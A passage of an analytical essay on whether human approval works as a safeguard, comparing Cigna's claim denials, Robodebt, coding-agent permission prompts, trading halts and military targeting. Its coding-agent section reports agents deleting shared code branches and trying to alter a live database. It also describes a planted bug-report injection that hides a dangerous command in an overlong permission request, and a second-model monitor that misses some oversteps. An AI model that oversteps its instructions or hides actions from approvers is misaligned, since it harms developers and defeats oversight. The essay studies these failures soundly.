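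After the article appeared, a member of Congress named Rodgers wrote to Cigna, suggesting that PxDx might be making patients pay for care their insurance should cover. Rodgers cited figures on prior authorizations, which are requests for approval before treatment. About 80 percent of appealed denials were overturned, ProPublica reported. The figure is weak evidence for this concern, because it involves a different kind of decision and people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

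Doctors who took longer could also put their jobs at risk. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. In its other reviews, where doctors did open files, it tracked their time by the minute, according to Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’*. Debby Day, who worked there for nearly 15 years, found files with the wrong name, the wrong body part or the wrong disease. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the record, which almost certainly prevented a denial. Day said managers warned her in 2020 that she could lose her job if she didn't work faster.

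### What courts and regulators have done about Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans stated that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and state law reserves denials based on medical necessity for a licensed physician or a competent health professional. Cigna answered that its doctors did make the decisions. The judge rejected Cigna's reading of the plans, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button," in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

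This is a rare judicial opinion on how little review is too little, but it came at an early stage, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Cigna produced a sworn statement that claims from three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. The judge dismissed those three plaintiffs' challenges to the system, along with all six plaintiffs' direct claims for unpaid benefits. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm."

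The case is moving slowly. In August 2026, lawyers for both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which lists two remaining plaintiffs. They proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to ask for permission to represent other patients. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027, more than five years after the denials that ProPublica counted. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

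California's Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC) acted sooner, fining Cigna's California subsidiary $500,000 for improperly denying payments as not medically necessary, according to its *2025 Year in Review* (2025). The regulator's summary does not name PxDx, but Becker's *12 payers recently fined by states* describes the violation as denying claims without a physician exercising clinical judgment. The fine is about a fifth of what Cigna expected to save each year by adding the nerve test alone. Cigna also agreed to change the faulty process and to re-review the claims it had denied under it. The re-review may matter more than the fine because it reaches patients who never appealed.

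### Robodebt: a correct total and a wrong debt

Australians on welfare report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit falls as they earn more. The tax office records what each employer paid them over the year. When the two figures didn't match, government staff used to ask for payslips or contact the employer. From 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services made recipients prove what they had earned, sometimes years earlier. If they didn't respond or couldn't find the payslips, the software spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

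Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, claims nothing, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (These figures are invented and simpler than the real rules.) This person reports everything correctly and owes nothing. But the annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight:

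supposed overpayment = 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850

The debt is false even though the annual income and the arithmetic are correct. The phone-based occupancy estimates in Gaza could likewise be accurate for a neighborhood as a whole but wrong for every house in it.

An officer who approved each debt after checking the annual figure and the calculation would have found nothing wrong. The old checks worked because payslips were separate evidence of when the money was earned. Collecting them took time, and the department had made only about 20,000 of these inquiries a year. According to a 2017 report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, the department expected to make about 783,000 in the scheme's first full year online.

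People began reporting false debts within months, but the scheme continued for years. In July 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that government lawyers had advised before the scheme began that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled the same way in five cases. The department did not appeal, though an appeal might have led to a public ruling on the whole scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same problem could not learn that someone had won.

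Court cases forced the government to change its method. It had taken a tax refund from Deanna Amato to cover a supposed debt of more than A$2,000. After Amato sued, officials recalculated the debt from her pay records and found it was A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded that the original debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone. When a Federal Court judge approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he put the total of unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that total and refunded it. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

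Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal." The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts. It recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in government and a body with the power to audit them.

### Coding agents and approval fatigue

A coding agent is an AI program that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Many agents ask permission before taking an action that could do damage. The developer reads the command and accepts or refuses it, possibly dozens of times an hour.

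Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approved 93 percent of its requests for approval. It attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. As with target lists, a high approval rate does not prove this by itself. If one of 1,000 requests is dangerous and a developer refuses 70, the approval rate doesn't show whether the dangerous request was among those refused.

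Anthropic's other data are more mixed. In a February 2026 study, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, it found that new users let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but the most experienced users are also those who chose to keep using the product, and an interruption may only mean that the developer had changed their mind.

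Harm does not always depend on a person approving something carelessly. Anthropic's list of its own incidents includes an agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to alter a live database. Attackers can also exploit the approval step. In 2025, researchers at the security company Checkmarx showed that text planted in a bug report could make a permission request so long that the dangerous part scrolled off the screen, so the developer would approve a command without having seen all of it.

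Developers of these tools have responded mainly by asking people for approval less often. In October 2025 Anthropic described a sandbox, an area where the agent can work freely but can't reach other files or websites. The sandbox reduced permission requests by 84 percent in the company's own use. In March 2026 Anthropic added a mode in which a second AI model checks each risky action and blocks those that go beyond what the user asked for. The second model receives the user's instructions and the proposed action, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't sway it toward approval.

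In Anthropic's tests, the second model wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The sample of 52 is small, and both models came from the same company, so they may miss the same errors. Anthropic said the mode was safer than running with no checks but did not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. The sandbox limits what a bad action can reach even if no one notices the error, but a bomb has no equivalent safeguard.

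### Does requiring a human make a bad system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they fail in two ways. First, people mostly cannot oversee algorithms well, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a system that it should have rejected. The agency can point to the human in charge, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on a front-line worker who had little control over the system.

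Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

Cigna's defense in court closely fits the second part of Green's argument, because the company pointed to the doctors' role to show that doctors had made the decisions. But what happened next counts partly against Green. The plans and state law required a doctor's decision. Although this requirement didn't prevent the denials, it gave patients a way to challenge them afterward, allowed the judge to find that 1.2 seconds fell short, and allowed the regulator to impose a fine. Without it, patients would have had to challenge the list itself, which is harder for an outsider.

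Green's critics have also questioned whether catching errors is the only reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list others, such as explaining a decision to the person it affects, taking responsibility for it, or slowing the process down. They agree with Green that adding a human often fails, but they want lawmakers to specify which of these jobs the human should do and then regulate the person and the machine as one system. An officer who is there to take responsibility, for example, needs the power to refuse but may not need expertise in satellite images.

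The evidence on whether people catch errors outside the laboratory is mixed. The strongest counterexample to Green's first claim is an earlier paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020). It studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Software gave each report a risk score, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Nobody had told the workers about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they did not depend on the score.

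By contrast, a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that professionals were as likely to follow an AI system that discriminated as one that didn't. The study had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The results may differ because a wrong risk score can look odd on its own, while discrimination shows up as a pattern over many decisions, which a person who sees one application at a time can't detect. If that is right, a targeting officer with a recent image might notice a single school listed as a barracks, but would be unlikely to notice that a program had begun to select too many police officers.

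In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) list two conditions for effective oversight besides information and the authority to refuse. The person must want to do the job properly and must be in control of their own actions, which exhaustion or fear can undermine. The Allegheny workers seem to have met all four conditions. Cigna's doctors could have refused a batch, but they saw no patient files and their scorecards rewarded speed.

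Green's proposal is harder to apply in wartime. An agency can publish its case for a welfare algorithm and wait for comments, but a military won't publish how it selects targets, and its software may change every few weeks. Legislators with security clearance could still ask for evidence that the human check works before they pay for the system, which would be a weaker review than Green's but would still come before the system causes harm.

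### Why trading halts work

Stock exchanges handle decisions far faster than any air force, and they have a safeguard that mostly works. If the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, every US stock exchange stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent triggers another 15-minute halt, though neither halt applies late in the afternoon. After a fall of 20 percent, the markets close for the day. Regulators introduced halts of this kind after the crash of October 1987. The 7 percent rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, and trading resumed each time.

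Even a very short halt may help. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds. Staff of the two federal market regulators reported that selling pressure eased during the pause and the price soon began to recover. One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but regulators found it persuasive enough to add five-minute pauses for individual stocks whose prices move too far too fast.

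In a trading halt, software stops the market on its own, and people then have time to look for errors, find cash or cancel orders. They don't approve anything in the way that an officer approves a strike. Several features make this easier than reviewing a target. The trigger is the market price, so it can't be out of date. No trader has to defy a superior to stop the market. The rule is public and applies to everyone, so stopping doesn't put one firm behind its rivals. Afterward, everyone can see within minutes whether prices have steadied. Exchanges can undo some of the damage, and after the Flash Crash they canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

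Trading halts can also go wrong. China introduced a halt rule in January 2016 with thresholds of 5 and 7 percent. These were so close together that the first halt seemed to make investors rush to sell before the second. On 7 January the market closed for the day after less than half an hour, and regulators dropped the rule that night. A stop rule for air strikes could similarly lead commanders who expected a suspension to rush to strike as many targets as possible beforehand.

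A halt also misses errors that don't affect the measure that triggers it. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had failed to update one of eight servers, and new orders set off old, unused code on it. The market as a whole barely moved, so no general halt followed. Before trading opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 automatic emails that referred to the error, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. As in Minab, the error came from something old that someone should have updated, and the warnings didn't stop anyone.

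### Do the comparisons hold up?

The table sets the cases beside what Israeli officers said about junior suspects in Gaza.

| Case | Volume | Evidence behind the decision | Cost of saying no | When an error comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | About 60,000 denials by one doctor in a month | Billing codes | A worse score for speed | Months later, if the patient appeals |
| Robodebt | About 783,000 inquiries planned in a year | Annual income | Lost savings for the government | Years later, mostly through the courts |
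| Coding agents | Up to dozens of requests an hour | The command, and the code if the developer looks | A short delay | Often within minutes, when something breaks |
| Trading halts | Millions of trades a day | Market prices | None for any one trader | Within minutes |
| Gaza | Dozens of names per officer per day | Mostly surveillance data | Pressure from superiors who wanted more targets | Often never |

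Every row involves high volume, including the one where the safeguard works, so volume alone doesn't make a safeguard fail. But it makes failure more likely when a person has to examine each case. Coding agents are the clearest example, because approval becomes a habit even though developers lose almost nothing by refusing.

Relying on one source of data is dangerous when it stands in for something that nobody measures directly. Annual income stood in for fortnightly income, a billing code for a patient's condition, and phone use for the number of people in a house. A trading halt also relies on one source, prices, but it doesn't have this problem because prices are what it is meant to control.

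Pressure not to refuse and weak feedback about wrong decisions seem to matter more. Both are present in Cigna, Robodebt and Gaza, and mostly absent from trading halts and coding agents. They reinforce each other, because a manager who never hears about wrong decisions will see a slow reviewer only as a source of delay. But five hand-picked cases aren't enough to separate one cause from another, and the systems differ in many other ways.

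Most of the differences between war and the civilian cases make human approval a weaker safeguard in war. Van Terheyden got the $350 back and Australia refunded the debts, though it could not undo the suicides. A strike on the wrong house can't be reversed at all. Even a 5 percent appeal rate gave Cigna some information about its mistakes, but a family on a target list doesn't know it is there and has nobody to appeal to. This also weakens the case for a very light check before a strike, since a military can't argue, as an insurer can, that quick decisions are tolerable because people can challenge them later.

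Deception also happens outside war. Patients and doctors can misstate a diagnosis, and the Checkmarx attack deceived the person giving approval. But an enemy has much stronger reasons to deceive and knows that attackers look for signs of civilian life. A rule against striking any building with a playground would protect real schools, but it would also give an armed group a reason to paint a playground on its headquarters. Trading halts mostly avoid this problem because pushing the whole market down by 7 percent would be enormously expensive.

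Secrecy may be the difference between military targeting and these other systems that governments could do most to reduce. Journalists exposed Cigna's PxDx with leaked spreadsheets, and the company has since had to give the patients' lawyers nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In Australia, the Robodebt royal commission could compel ministers to testify and officials to hand over legal advice they had kept from the public. Targeting records are mostly classified, with good reason during a war, because they reveal sources and methods. But Robodebt's worst years came after officials had been told the scheme was unlawful, when the people who knew this wanted it to continue. A military could reduce the risk of similar concealment by giving its rejection rates and casualty comparisons to an inspector general who doesn't answer to the commander running the campaign.
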